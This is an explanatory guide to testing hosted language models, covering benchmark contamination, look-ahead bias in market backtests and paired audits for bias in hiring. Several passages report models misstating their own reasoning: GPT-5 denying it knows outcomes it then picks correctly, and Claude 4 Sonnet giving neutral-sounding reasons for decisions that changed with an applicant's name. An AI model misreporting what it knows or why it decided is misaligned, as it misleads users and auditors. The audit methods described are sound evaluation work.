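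GPT-4o solved 92.9 percent of the new problems, so by the score equation, even perfect recall could have raised its score on the GSM8K questions it had seen by only 7.1 points. If 30 percent of GSM8K had leaked, its overall score would have risen by at most about 2 points. A gap near zero therefore shows that the old score was about right, but not that a strong model is uncontaminated.

A gap can also have causes other than leaked questions. The researchers measured the probability that each model with available log-probabilities assigned to the text of GSM8K, and compared this with the model's drop. The rank correlation was a modest 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, yet it assigned the text a relatively low probability. Its makers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and that model may have passed on the right reasoning for GSM8K without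 passing on the questions. Choosing the version of a model that does best on a public test would also produce a gap.

Scale AI promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so nobody should now treat it as a fresh test.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Some new models still reproduce the old arithmetic problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four models with downloadable weights that had been through pretraining but little or no post-training, giving each a few solved examples and one test question, then letting it continue past its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1 percent of the GSM8K test questions, with the reference answers.

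The paper then recalculates each score, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's score on GSM8K falls from 91.2 to 17.2 percent. The lower score is a useful warning but a poor estimate of ability, because ERNIE could surely have solved many of the reproduced questions without having seen them. The published figures allow a better estimate. ERNIE earned its 17.2 points on the 19.9 percent of questions it did not reproduce, so it got about 86 percent of those right, compared with about 92 percent of the ones it reproduced. If the questions it did not reproduce were unseen, the leak added only about 5 points. But ERNIE may have trained on those too without being able to recite them, and only a test with new problems could settle that.

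Coding tests show larger gaps. DeepSWE, which Artificial Analysis used in its index for a few months, has 113 tasks. According to Epoch AI, its creators tried to limit contamination by writing the tasks from scratch and never submitting the solutions to the public projects. A later test, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or the starting code in 89 of those tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 percent on the original version to 62.5 percent on the changed one, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8 to 68.0 percent.

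They also watched Kimi-K3.1-Pro solve 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. In nine of them, according to an automatic judge, it mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi-K3, did so in one. This makes it more plausible that Kimi's drop on MaxxBench reflects knowledge of particular tests, but the changed tasks may simply be harder.

Other comparisons have found little or no inflation. *GIM* (2026) introduces a test of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, split into a public part and a private part. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two parts correlated at about 0.97, and no model did noticeably better on the public part. Such a comparison might miss a leak that helped every model equally, but the public part still ranked the models correctly.

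*Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) compares the accuracy of eight models on public data and on four private datasets. Only one, Decider Flash, was significantly more accurate on the public data, by 4.7 points (uncertainty range 0.4 to 9.1). One such result among eight models could easily be luck. Language models wrote the private datasets, which is far cheaper than paying $150 a question. The insurer could do the same, but someone who knows claims should check every item. It also shouldn't write the questions with a model it is about to test, because that model may score higher on questions in its own style.

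### The new test may just be harder

The obvious objection to all these comparisons is that the gap between an old test and a new one mixes two things:

gap = inflation + difference in difficulty

*MCP-Atlas* (2026) introduces a test of how well models use software tools, with 500 public and 500 private tasks. Nearly every model scored higher on the public tasks, with gaps ranging from −0.8 to +9.6 points. Even a random split of 1,000 tasks would often leave one half about 3 points harder than the other, and every model would then show a gap in the same direction. The paper treats the gaps as a reason to investigate further, not as evidence that models memorised the tasks.

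Comparing the gaps of different models does much to separate contamination from differences in difficulty. In MCP-Atlas, the average gap between public and private scores was 3.8 points for open models, 4.8 for Anthropic's, 5.2 for Google's and 8.4 for OpenAI's. If the private tasks are about 4 points harder for every model, that explains most of the gap for the first three groups and about half of it for OpenAI's models. The rest could be contamination, or the public half could contain more tasks that OpenAI's models happen to be good at.

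Matching the tests more carefully helps too, though it is hard to know when the match is close enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes researchers who built a matching version of a public question-answering test and required it to pass four statistical checks before using it. Some of the 20 models they tested still scored up to 16 points higher on the public version. The checks make contamination a more likely explanation, but they cover only the differences someone thought to measure.

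An older model can serve as a control. If a model released before the public test scores equally well on both versions, they are probably equally hard. Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, but the largest GPT-2 solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems in either set, so its results are almost useless for comparing difficulty. The control needs to get a fair share of the questions right. For an examination that appeared online in 2025, the insurer could use a downloadable model from 2024.

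People can also act as the control. The insurer could give half of each examination to 20 of its loss adjusters. If they average 70 percent on the old questions and 64 percent on the new ones, about 6 points of a model's 14-point drop are probably because the new questions are harder.

The insurer needs to do all this work only if it wants to know how inflated the old score was. To choose between two models, it can ignore the old examination and give both the new one, since a hard question is then hard for both.

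### How many questions a customer needs

A score on a sample of questions is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends mostly on the size of the sample. The usual 95 percent margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With 400 questions and 60 percent correct, the margin is 4.8 points, so the model's accuracy on questions of this kind is probably between 55 and 65 percent. With 100 questions it is 9.6 points. To halve the margin, the insurer has to write four times as many questions.

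The gap between two scores has a wider margin of error than either score, because both scores are uncertain. If the model got 74 percent on 1,000 old questions and 60 percent on 400 new ones, the gap is 14 points with a margin of 5.5, which is clearly more than chance would explain. But the insurer could not reliably detect inflation of 2 points, however many new questions it wrote, because the score on the old examination alone has a margin of 2.7 points.

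Comparing two models is easier if both answer the same questions. Suppose model A gets 240 of the 400 right and model B gets 216, a lead of 6 points. If they had answered different questions, the margin would be 6.8 points and the lead could be luck. On the same questions, only those where the models disagree matter. If A alone was right on b questions and B alone on d, the margin is roughly

1.96 × √(b + d − (b − d)²/n) / n

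With b = 50 and d = 26, this comes to 4.2 points, so A is probably better. The insurer should therefore record the result for each question, not just the totals.

These formulas assume the questions are independent. If the insurer writes ten questions about each of 40 claims files, a model that misreads one file may get all ten wrong, and the real margin will be wider than 4.8 points. Writing one question about each of 400 files would be much better.

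### Using a private test without giving it away

Running a private test on a hosted model risks user contamination, because the provider may train on the questions. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, measured how often researchers took this risk in ChatGPT's first year.

One review found 212 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, the researchers used the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what people typed. From 1 March 2023, the policy excluded data sent through OpenAI's paid software interface (the API). The 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets to OpenAI, including more than 95 percent of the material in each of 142 datasets. Some researchers also typed in the correct answers.

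The total is less alarming than it sounds, because about 94 percent of the items came from datasets that the researchers had not divided into training and test portions, and only about 260,000 came from portions set aside for testing or development. When a paper didn't state how much of a dataset it used, Balloccu and colleagues assumed it used all of it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of this data the company trained on. But some of the datasets had never been published, so OpenAI may have gained material that no other provider had, which would make later comparisons between providers unfair.

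The difference between consumer and business products still matters, since OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on data from ChatGPT. Anthropic's exceptions for feedback and flagged inputs could also affect an insurer, whose test claims about arson or staged accidents might trigger a flag. Someone who presses the thumbs-down button on a bad answer might submit the whole conversation as feedback.

A provider that promises not to train on inputs may still store them. Providers commonly keep business customers' inputs for a limited time to look for misuse, and staff or contractors may be able to read them. Before running its test, the insurer should get written answers about training, storage and the exceptions to both, for the exact product and account it will use. *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a private test of grammar and translation, lists guarantees against training among the protections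 researchers have proposed. A customer cannot check whether a provider keeps such a guarantee, but a breach of contract would at least have consequences.

The insurer can also limit what it sends. It should keep the answer key on its own computers, which means not using the provider's model to grade answers against it. Scale AI sent GSM1k through providers' APIs but held back a small number of finished problems in case the rest leaked. The insurer could likewise hold back 100 questions until a new version of the model arrives. If that version does much better on the 400 questions already sent than on those 100, the 400 may have leaked. With so few questions, the gap would have to be about 11 points to rule out luck, so this check would detect only a serious leak.

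Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that private tests make it harder for others to verify results. They propose publishing the internal numbers a model calculates from each test question instead of the question's text. A compatible model could continue from those numbers to produce an answer, but would have little to train on. The idea is still largely theoretical, and customers of hosted models couldn't use it because they can send only ordinary inputs such as text.

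### Tests renewed by date

Another way to keep a test newer than the training data is to keep replacing its questions. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of about 1,000 questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and data analysis. Many come from recent competitions, news articles and scientific papers. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the questions, and the team withholds the new ones for a month. Every question has a definite right answer, so a program can grade the answers. By 2026, LiveBench had grown from 18 tasks to 21, according to *Position* (2026).

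Its questions are recent, but not necessarily newer than the model. Suppose a test replaces a sixth of its questions at the start of every month and publishes each batch a month later. Of the six batches in use when GPT-6 Astra came out, four would have been public by 6 August 2026, when OpenAI was still collecting data for the model, so c in the score equation could have been as high as two thirds. A customer should look at the results for questions published after the model's last collection date, and ignore the overall score.

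Some tests make this easier. LiveMathematicianBench, which turns theorems from new mathematics papers into multiple-choice questions, reports accuracy for each month. A sharp drop after a model's training cutoff would suggest contamination, unless the later theorems were harder. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes building a new private test from each six months' scientific papers in eight fields. A program asks models to put sentences in order, fill gaps or predict what comes next, so renewing the test takes little work. However, reordering the sentences of a physics paper has little to do with judging a claim.

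Renewing a test also makes its scores hard to compare over time. LiveBench's team tends to replace the oldest and easiest tasks, so a model that hasn't changed can score lower in September than in March. If the insurer renews its own test, it should also run the old model snapshot on the new questions while the provider still offers that snapshot.

An insurer closes claims every week, so it can build a fresh test with known outcomes from claims that it received and settled after the model's last collection date. New questions about old facts are less safe, because the training data may already contain the facts, just as it may contain the outcome of an event that a model is asked to forecast. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tests 20 models on questions about company annual reports. The test's creator kept the questions off the web until publication,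 but companies usually publish the reports themselves, so a model may have been trained on the figures. The paper compares models with different training cutoffs to check for such leaks.

### Practising the type of question

A new test removes the advantage of having seen the questions, but a model trained on thousands of similar ones still has an advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such training "training on the test task". They argue that it distorts comparisons between models, though they don't consider it cheating.

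Researchers compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. Models trained after November 2023 did better than older ones trained with the same computing power, by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar practice.

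Another experiment makes it unlikely that leaked questions explain the newer models' advantage. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models did no better than older ones when the researchers measured which answer each model assigned the highest probability. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, with the options listed as in MMLU, the newer models scored higher. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have been better at the multiple-choice format itself.

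GSM1k could not have detected this kind of advantage. Its problems are so similar to GSM8K's that practice would raise both scores equally and leave no gap. In the score equation, practice raises a(unseen) as well as a(seen).

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend fine-tuning all models on the same task data before testing them. The insurer can't do this with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, because it can no longer start fine-tuning them. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt is not an adequate substitute, because the newer models still had their advantage when the researchers included five in every MMLU and GSM8K prompt.

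The distortion matters less when the test closely resembles the job. A model trained on professional examinations may do well on a brand-new loss adjusters' paper and still misjudge real claims, which aren't multiple-choice. The insurer would learn more by giving each model 400 recently closed claims files and asking it to decide, as the insurer's staff had to, whether to pay, ask for more evidence or refer the claim to an investigator. A model trained on similar files will probably score higher, but it should also be better at the insurer's work.

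## Testing forecasts on years the model has already read about

The insurer can build a fresh test from recently closed claims because most of their outcomes were never public. But many organisations hold private records about events whose outcomes are public. An investment fund may keep its analysts' notes private, for example, but newspapers and databases report later share prices. If the fund uses old notes to test a hosted model's market forecasts, the model has probably seen those prices in its training data, even though it has never seen the notes.

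Funds run a forecasting method on past data to see how well it would have done, which they call a backtest. The result suffers from look-ahead bias if the method uses information that nobody had on the date of the forecast. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) gives an example from July 2020, when Kodak received a loan to make drug ingredients and its shares rose 318 percent the next day. When asked whether the news of the loan was good or bad for the shares, a model answered "good" with complete confidence. That answer may have come from a general inference that loans help companies, or from the wide press coverage of the surge in the model's training data.

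In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) use events that nobody could have predicted to tell recall from reasoning. They divide an outcome into a part that was predictable from the information available at the time and a part that was not. A forecast has look-ahead bias if it is correlated with the unpredictable part.

Researchers gave Meta's Llama 2 extracts from 1,000 earnings calls held from September to November 2019, in which companies presented their results to investors. They asked the model for each company's risks in 2020 and told it to consider only information up to the call. "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8 percent of the answers, although the disease had not been named when the calls took place. Without the instruction, it appeared in 12.2 percent.

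Sarkar and Vafa also asked Llama 2 to pick the winners of 732 races for the US House of Representatives from the candidates' biographies. Even in races won by 0.5 to 2 percent, which political scientists treat as coin tosses, the model was right 70 to 80 percent of the time. The biographies came from a website that people keep updating, so later edits may have revealed some of the winners.

### What GPT-4o remembered about the markets

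Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested recall more directly in *The Memorization Problem*. They gave a snapshot of GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, only the name and date of an economic figure and asked for its value. They also showed it the front-page headlines from one day's Wall Street Journal and asked for the date.

| Question | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
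| Closing level of the S&P 500 share index | Average error 0.6% | Average error 16.9% |
| Whether that level was up or down on the day before | 80.6% right | 45.7% right |
| US unemployment rate | Average error 0.03 points | Average error 0.26 points |
| Exact date of the headlines | 47.0% right | 7.9% right |

The direction of the index matters most to a fund. When the researchers supplied the previous two days' closing levels, the average error after the cutoff fell to 0.6 percent, because the index rarely moves far in a day. But GPT-4o got the direction right only 54 percent of the time after the cutoff, compared with 81 percent before it.

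Recall was weaker for small companies. In the decade before the cutoff, GPT-4o's average error on month-end share prices was 3 percent for the largest fifth of companies and 15 percent for the smallest fifth. The problem is therefore smaller, but still present, for a fund that trades little-known shares.

A fund could easily miss the problem. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the two previous closing levels and asked it to forecast the index, it got the direction right only 49 percent of the time, even for days before the cutoff. Yet it had recalled most of those directions when asked differently. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that any test of memory gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorised.

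They also present a proof that a backtest cannot reveal a model's forecasting skill. The fund wants to know what the model would have forecast if the same training had used only text up to a given date, but it can only question the model trained on everything. That model may give a correct answer by recalling the outcome, and a wrong answer may be either a genuine forecast or an imitation of what people believed at the time.

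The proof is less powerful than it sounds, because it assumes nothing about how an instruction to ignore later events affects the model. A fund that made a reasonable assumption about this effect might learn something from a backtest, but the experiments suggest that few such assumptions are safe.

### Telling the model to ignore later events

Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o that its knowledge ended in December 2010 and asked for US economic growth in each quarter. When they put this restriction only in the standing instructions a customer writes for the model, GPT-4o correctly placed growth above or below 2.5 percent in 98 percent of the quarters after that date that it answered. They report 40 percent for quarters after GPT-4o's real cutoff, based on six quarters at most.

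Repeating the restriction in the question had more effect. GPT-4o then declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got 9 of the other 13 right. The fund still could not tell whether the model had forecast those 13 or recalled them.

A newer test covers a wider range of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, wrote multiple-choice questions about 2,226 dated facts, such as share prices, inflation figures and interest-rate decisions. They measured accuracy mainly on 1,340 of these, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 scored 76 percent, compared with about 27 percent expected from guessing.

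In another version, the model also had to state whether it already knew the outcome or was predicting it. Telling GPT-5 to assume an earlier date cut the share of answers in which it claimed to know from 39 to 1 percent, but its accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 percent. For example, when told that it was 31 December 2020, it answered that it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then picked the correct $55.51 from four options. With such instructions, GPT-5 was right 83 percent of the time on the period its training data covered and 39 percent of the time afterwards. A fund that backtested only on the earlier period would greatly overestimate the model's ability to forecast.

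Discarding the outcomes that a model reports knowing does not help much either. GPT-5 correctly answered questions on 75 percent of the facts it had reported not knowing, counting only facts from the period its training data covered.

Qian and colleagues also compared providers' stated cutoffs with the point at which accuracy dropped. GPT-5's accuracy dropped at the cutoff OpenAI had stated. Llama 3.3's fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023. The researchers suggest choosing test periods by the measured date, with a margin for error. If the stated date is later than the measured one, it is safer to use the stated date, because a model may have memorised scattered facts from months in which its average score is near chance.

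### Hiding the names

A fund can remove company names and dates from its notes to give the model fewer cues for recalling what it has read. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this on earnings calls, replacing names, places, dates and numbers with labels such as "location_x". GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta or Microsoft, 66 percent of those by large companies and 31 percent of those by small ones. From one call about delayed shipments and retail backlogs, it correctly named the furniture maker Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year. Sarkar and Vafa found similar results with GPT-4, which named the company in 70 percent of extracts with the company's name removed and in 61 percent with product names removed as well.

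Short texts are easier to disguise. GPT-4o named the right company from a single masked headline 7.5 percent of the time in a test on the largest companies. That is slightly above the 7.0 percent it would have scored by always naming the company with the most headlines. The researchers compare the result with random guessing, which would have scored 1.4 percent.

Masking costs little money but removes information a forecaster needs. "A company reported weak demand" is anonymous and almost useless. If the fund adds that the company makes smartphones and the weak demand was in China in late 2018, the forecast may improve, but the company is obviously Apple. Even if the model cannot identify the company, it may recognise the industry and use what its training data contained about how that industry fared.

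The fund can at least check for recall before it trusts a backtest. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a method that diagnoses the bias but does not try to remove it. The method starts by giving the model only a company's name and the date of the outcome. If the model can report that Kodak's shares soared the next day without being shown the news about the loan, its "forecast" from that news is no evidence of skill. A model that cannot recall the outcome from the name and date may still recall it when it reads the full story.

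### How long the fund would have to wait

The simplest remedy is to test only on days after the training data ends. OpenAI collected data for GPT-6 Astra until 6 August 2026, so by early December the fund has four months to test on, or about 84 trading days.

Suppose the model predicts whether the market will rise or fall each day, and is really right 55 percent of the time. That could be a valuable edge for a fund. The number of independent forecasts needed to tell it from chance is

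n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5 / 0.05]² = 784

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real edge. The 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong forecast, and the 0.05 is the edge over a coin toss. At one forecast per trading day, or about 252 a year, 784 forecasts take just over three years, so the test would end in September 2029. OpenAI is retiring its first GPT-5 snapshot after sixteen months, so GPT-6 Astra will probably be retired by then.

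With 84 forecasts, the test would detect the edge about 15 percent of the time. It would need 196 forecasts, or about nine months, for a model that was right 60 percent of the time, and 4,900 forecasts, or more than 19 years, for one that was right 52 percent of the time.

Small samples from after a model's training cutoff can mislead in either direction. In one of Lopez-Lira and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o predicted the direction of Google's shares correctly 57 percent of the time before its cutoff and 74 percent afterwards, but the later figure came from only 27 predictions, of which 20 were right. They warn against citing similar accuracy over a short period after the cutoff as proof that memory played no part in a long backtest.

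Forecasting many shares each day would shorten the wait, but shares tend to rise and fall together, so the forecasts would not be independent. If the correlation between the results of any two forecasts on the same day is 0.2, 50 forecasts give only as much information as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 4.6, independent ones. The fund would then need about eight months. If there were no crash in those eight months, the fund still would not know how the model behaves in one.

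*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes the same problem, that long backtests are misleading and the periods the model has not read about are too short. It proposes prompting the model to recall past outcomes, then subtracting the effect of that memory from the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The method requires access to those scores as the model writes its answer, so customers of hosted models cannot use it.

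### Models trained only on older text

A fund could also keep its test period and use a model trained only on text from before that period. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out a framework for economists, argues that economists can manage leakage through careful choice of model and research design. Sarkar and Vafa recommend families of models with a series of training cutoffs, so that a forecast for 2015 can come from a model whose text ends in 2014. The training text must also be selected without hindsight. A collection of articles only about companies that still exist today would teach a model that companies usually survive.

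Several such families now exist, including one presented in *DatedGPT* (2026). They avoid leakage by design, but they are small. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) names computing power and the limited supply of historical text as the main obstacles. Qian and colleagues tested three families with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. All scored close to chance on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, so they had learned very little about the economy.

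Some results from small models are encouraging. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) compares dated models with larger ordinary ones at predicting share returns from news, and concludes that at least 54 percent of the predictability remains without leakage. The other 46 percent may come from look-ahead bias, or from the ordinary models being larger and trained on more text. This is good evidence that forecasting from news can work, but it does not show whether GPT-6 Astra does it well. To find out, the fund would need a version of GPT-6 Astra trained only on older text, which OpenAI does not offer and which would be very expensive to train.

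### Forecasting live

The most trustworthy test is to record each forecast before the outcome exists. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes such a test, in which models estimate economic indicators before their official release. Live forecasting works even if the provider has misstated the training cutoff. It also lets the fund test a model that searches the web, which might find the answer online in a backtest. If the fund logs every forecast, nobody can try 20 prompts on past data and report only the best one.

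Live forecasting means waiting for each outcome, and a monthly indicator provides only 12 a year. Meanwhile, the fund must pay for the model and the staff, and either risk money on an unproven method or forgo any profit from it. When the provider retires the model, the fund can continue the record with the model that replaces it. After three years, the fund would know how well using the latest model had worked, but not how good the newest model is.

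### When hindsight is harmless

Some uses of a model on old documents don't have this problem. If the fund wants a history of the 2008 financial crisis, it helps that the model's training data covers how the crisis ended. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. The answer would not change if the task were to copy the reported revenue from a 2007 earnings call, count the words in the call or list the speakers.

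Knowing about the crash might well change a summary of the "main risks" in that call, because someone who knows about it will notice the remark about mortgages. It might well also change a judgement of whether an article from 2007 is optimistic about housing. A fund that feeds such summaries or ratings into a backtest reintroduces the bias, even if it never asks the model for a forecast.

Any organisation that tests predictions against published outcomes has the same problem. A law firm might ask a model to predict old court decisions from the written arguments, but the model may have read the judgments. Removing the parties' names would seldom help, since the facts of a reported case are usually distinctive. Waiting for new decisions is even slower than in finance, because the US Supreme Court decides only about 60 argued cases a year, so collecting 784 would take about 13 years. Similarly,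 if a drug company tests a model on finished clinical trials, the drug and the disease may be enough to identify the published result.

The training data may also include the outcomes of some of the insurer's claims, for example if a warehouse fire made the news and a court later convicted the owner of arson.

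## Auditing a hosted model for bias in hiring

An employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. If it screens applications with a hosted model, it therefore can't find bias by counting the model's mistakes, and it can't examine or rebalance the training data. But it can send the model the same application twice under different names and check whether the answer changes.

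### The paired audit

Suppose an insurer uses a hosted model to decide which applicants for claims-handling jobs to interview. For a paired audit, it makes two copies of a past application that are identical except for the name, such as Emily Baker on one and Lakisha Robinson on the other. It sends the copies in separate requests, with the same instructions and job description it uses for real applicants, and repeats this with many other applications and pairs of names. If the model selects applicants with names like Emily Baker more often than chance would explain, the names must be the reason.

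Economists developed the method to test human recruiters. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes how Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with distinctively White names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

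A model is easier to test than a recruiter, because the first copy of an application doesn't affect how it handles the second. A name can suggest education and income as well as race, so the insurer needs to use many names for each group. Because a hosted model's answers vary between runs, the insurer should also send some applications twice unchanged. If 4 percent of those identical pairs get different answers, a similar share of the Emily and Lakisha pairs will differ for reasons unrelated to the names.

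### Telling bias from luck

Suppose the insurer sends 1,000 pairs. In 910 of them, the model treats both applicants alike. In 60, only the applicant from group A gets an interview, and in 30, only the applicant from group B does. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 90 pairs with different answers. If names made no difference, each of those pairs would be as likely to go A's way as B's, like 90 tosses of a coin. With b for the pairs that went to A and c for those that went to B, the statistic is

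χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

A value of 10 or more would occur by chance alone in about 2 of every 1,000 audits (p ≈ 0.002). Gao and colleagues use a slightly more conservative version of the test, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That version gives 9.3 here, and p is still about 0.002.

Smaller gaps need far more pairs. If a share d of the pairs get different answers, the number of pairs that gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap g is roughly

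n ≈ 7.84 × d / g²

If d is 9 percent, as in the example, the insurer needs about 780 pairs to detect a 3-percentage-point gap and about 7,000 to detect a 1-point gap.

### The four-fifths rule

American employers have long used a cruder check. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. Adverse impact means that a procedure puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

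The rule and McNemar's test can disagree, because the rule also depends on how many pairs got two interviews. The first two rows below have the same 60 and 30 pairs as before. The third is a small audit in which only A got an interview in five pairs, and only B in two.

| Audit | Pairs with two interviews | A's rate | B's rate | B's rate ÷ A's | Four-fifths rule | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
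| 1,000 pairs, lenient model | 400 | 46% | 43% | 0.93 | Pass | 10 |
| 1,000 pairs, strict model | 40 | 10% | 7% | 0.70 | Fail | 10 |
| 100 pairs, strict model | 5 | 10% | 7% | 0.70 | Fail | 1.3 |

The lenient model passes the four-fifths rule even though its bias is almost certainly real, while the small audit fails it on a split of five to two that could easily be luck. The insurer should calculate both figures, because McNemar's test shows whether a gap is likely to be real and the ratio shows how much it matters to the people it disadvantages. Passing the four-fifths rule does not guarantee safety in court, because the guidelines allow a smaller difference to count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

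### A model that passes a simple test can fail a realistic one

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names and pronouns on real résumés from IT workers. They tested three hosted models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four downloadable models from Google and Mistral.

The simple prompt contained little beyond the task, the résumé and an instruction not to discriminate. With it, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero, as earlier researchers had found. The realistic version added an employer's name, such as Meta or General Motors, and text about its culture from its careers pages. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

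With the same résumés and the same instructions against bias, interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gap for Mistral's model grew from 2 to 11 points. When the hosted models had to answer only yes or no for a job at Meta, their racial gaps were between 6 and 9 points. Every gap favoured Black over White candidates or women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's text caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they removed those passages.

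The researchers tried four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to three paragraphs on neutrality. One explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups. The main results are averages over all four, so they show how much bias remained despite the instructions, but not how much the instructions removed. Some combinations of model, employer and instruction produced gaps of up to 15 points, and the researchers could not predict which combinations would do so.

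Asking the hosted models to give a reason before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta test. The gap came back when the prompt also required the top 10 percent. An employer that tests a shorter or more lenient prompt than the one it uses may therefore get a clean result that doesn't apply to its own screening.

Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, but it never mentioned race or gender in its written reasoning. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of increasingly responsible experience. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly because the format was outdated and the candidate lacked experience at a modern technology company. A manager who saw only one of these explanations would probably have found it reasonable.

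### Why newer audits differ in direction

Gao and colleagues audited 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They paired invented candidates with about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and asked each model whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. The table gives some of the results. The last two columns were calculated from the published figures, with McNemar's statistic in its basic form.

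| Model | Comparison | Gap (points) | Pairs won by each side | McNemar statistic | Lower rate ÷ higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | Race | 2.1 for White names | 953 to 443 | 186 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Race | 3.0 for Black names | 2,183 to 1,460 | 143 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | Sex | 5.8 for women | 3,926 to 1,137 | 1,536 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Race | 0.1 for Black names | 904 to 871 | 0.6 | 1.00 |
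| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Sex | 0.1 for men | 1,738 to 1,684 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White or male names. Every later model either favoured Black and female names or showed no clear gap. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women is the only result in the study that fails the four-fifths rule. Llama's racial gap of 3 points passes easily. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a similar gap of 3.2 points among human recruiters, but it fails the rule because callback rates were so low that the ratio between them was about 0.67.

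GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither racial group overall, which is good news, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 7.4 percent of the racial pairs. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but a candidate could still miss an interview because of them.

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced the prejudice in its pretraining text, that post-training then overcorrected later models, and that newer methods have brought models closer to neutral. This fits what Karvonen and Marks found. But the evidence for the first stage comes from a single 2023 model, and outsiders can't check the explanation without seeing the post-training data.

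The newest of these studies found gaps in favour of men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five older models 2,484 résumés in twelve versions each, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. One task was to estimate a salary, and every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent.

Both 2026 studies tested GPT-4o-mini. In one, it put male candidates' salaries $899 higher on average, but in Gao and colleagues' audit it was 1.85 points more likely to advance women. This may be because the model applies different associations to pay and to interviews. If so, an employer using it for both would need to audit each use separately.

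Another explanation is that the two teams changed different things. Keita and colleagues also varied the wording, so that a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, they changed only the name, title and pronouns. The male version then got a significantly higher estimate from three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four playing a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the original gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest.

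The prompt also affects the results. Keita and colleagues cite an earlier study in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the same request. In the racial audit, GPT-5.4-mini advanced 78 percent of candidates. The prompt had no description of company culture and did not ask for only the top 10 percent. Adding those elements brought out bias in Karvonen and Marks's models, so an insurer that interviews one applicant in ten should not assume that GPT-5.4-mini would remain neutral. It also can't assume anything about GPT-6 Astra, which neither team tested.

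### What a paired audit misses

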